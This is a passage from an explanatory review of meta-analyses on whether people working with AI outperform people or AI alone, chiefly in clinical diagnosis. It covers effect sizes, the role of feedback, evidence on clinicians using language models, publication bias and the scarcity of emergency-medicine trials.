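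The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average conceals a large difference between experiments in which the AI was stronger and those in which people were.

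| Better alone | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The two figures in the bottom row are the same because the person alone did better than the AI alone. In the top row, people with AI scored 0.74 above people alone and 0.54 below the AI, so they closed a little over half of the gap. This corresponds to a k of about 0.6 in the model above, though the calculation is rough because the experiments had different standard deviations.

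A stronger AI therefore makes augmentation larger and complementarity less likely. Liu and colleagues found that juniors benefit most, which is a result about augmentation. This is compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding on complementarity, that combinations work best when the human is stronger. A junior may improve greatly with AI and still do worse than the AI alone, while a senior may improve only slightly and outperform it.

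Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI is slightly biased against the combination. Researchers choose the better one using the same noisy measurements, so they sometimes choose the one that did well by chance. If the person and the AI are really equal, and each average has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, choosing the higher one raises the baseline by about 0.11. That is about half the overall loss of 0.23, but it can't explain the loss of 0.54 when the AI was stronger, because the bias is small when one side is clearly ahead.

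The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the type of task. It was negative when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as in most diagnostic studies, but not when they created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). In over 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to show that dividing the work is better.

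Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that these experiments underestimate what people and AI can do together because participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Participants typically did 30 tasks in one session and never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on the right answers. Combinations averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

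The pattern was stronger when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). That makes sense, because people can learn which explanations to trust only if they find out which answers were right. But no experiment randomised people to receive feedback or not, so the difference could come from other features of the studies. Even if feedback helps, it is less promising for medicine than for many other fields, because a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a woman she cleared had cancer, and may never learn it unless the programme tells her.

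### Meta-analyses from 2026

The October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues draws on almost entirely different studies, but its results are similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Removing 8 outlying experiments reduced that loss to −0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the 1,955 effect sizes may be wrong.

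There is far less to pool on clinicians using language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies published by June 2025. Two measured diagnostic accuracy in a way that could be pooled. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is practically useless. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model didn't always do better than it.

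*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five randomised trials of clinicians with and without AI, mostly reading chest X-rays. It had no AI-alone arm. The average gain was 0.18 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero, and leaving out one trial made it non-significant. Even this modest result needs caution, because it is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figures of 0.38 for four of the trials and 0.02 for the fifth, which was small. The paper's specialty groups also add up to six trials rather than five.

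### What pooling can't fix

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which clinicians review prepared cases. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials, and pooling more studies of written cases can't make up for that shortage.

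Publication bias is a bigger problem for augmentation than for complementarity. In both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Neither meta-analysis found a significant pattern of this kind when comparing the combination with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. A preference for publishing successes would also tend to make complementarity look more common than it is, so publication bias probably doesn't explain its rarity.

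Pooled results also go out of date as models improve. The 2024 results suggest that if AI overtakes clinicians at more tasks, clinicians will gain more from using it, but clinicians with AI will less often outperform AI alone. A pooled average from older systems could then underestimate augmentation and overestimate complementarity.

Little of this research covers emergencies. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* included one trial in emergency medicine, which found almost no gain (0.01 standard deviations) and involved reading chest X-rays, not resuscitation. Meta-analyses also put speed and accuracy on the same scale, which, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't make them equally important in practice. An average that treats a delay in reading a mammogram the same as a delay in responding to a cardiac arrest is little help in deciding whether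 a dispatcher or a resuscitation team should wait for an AI's advice.
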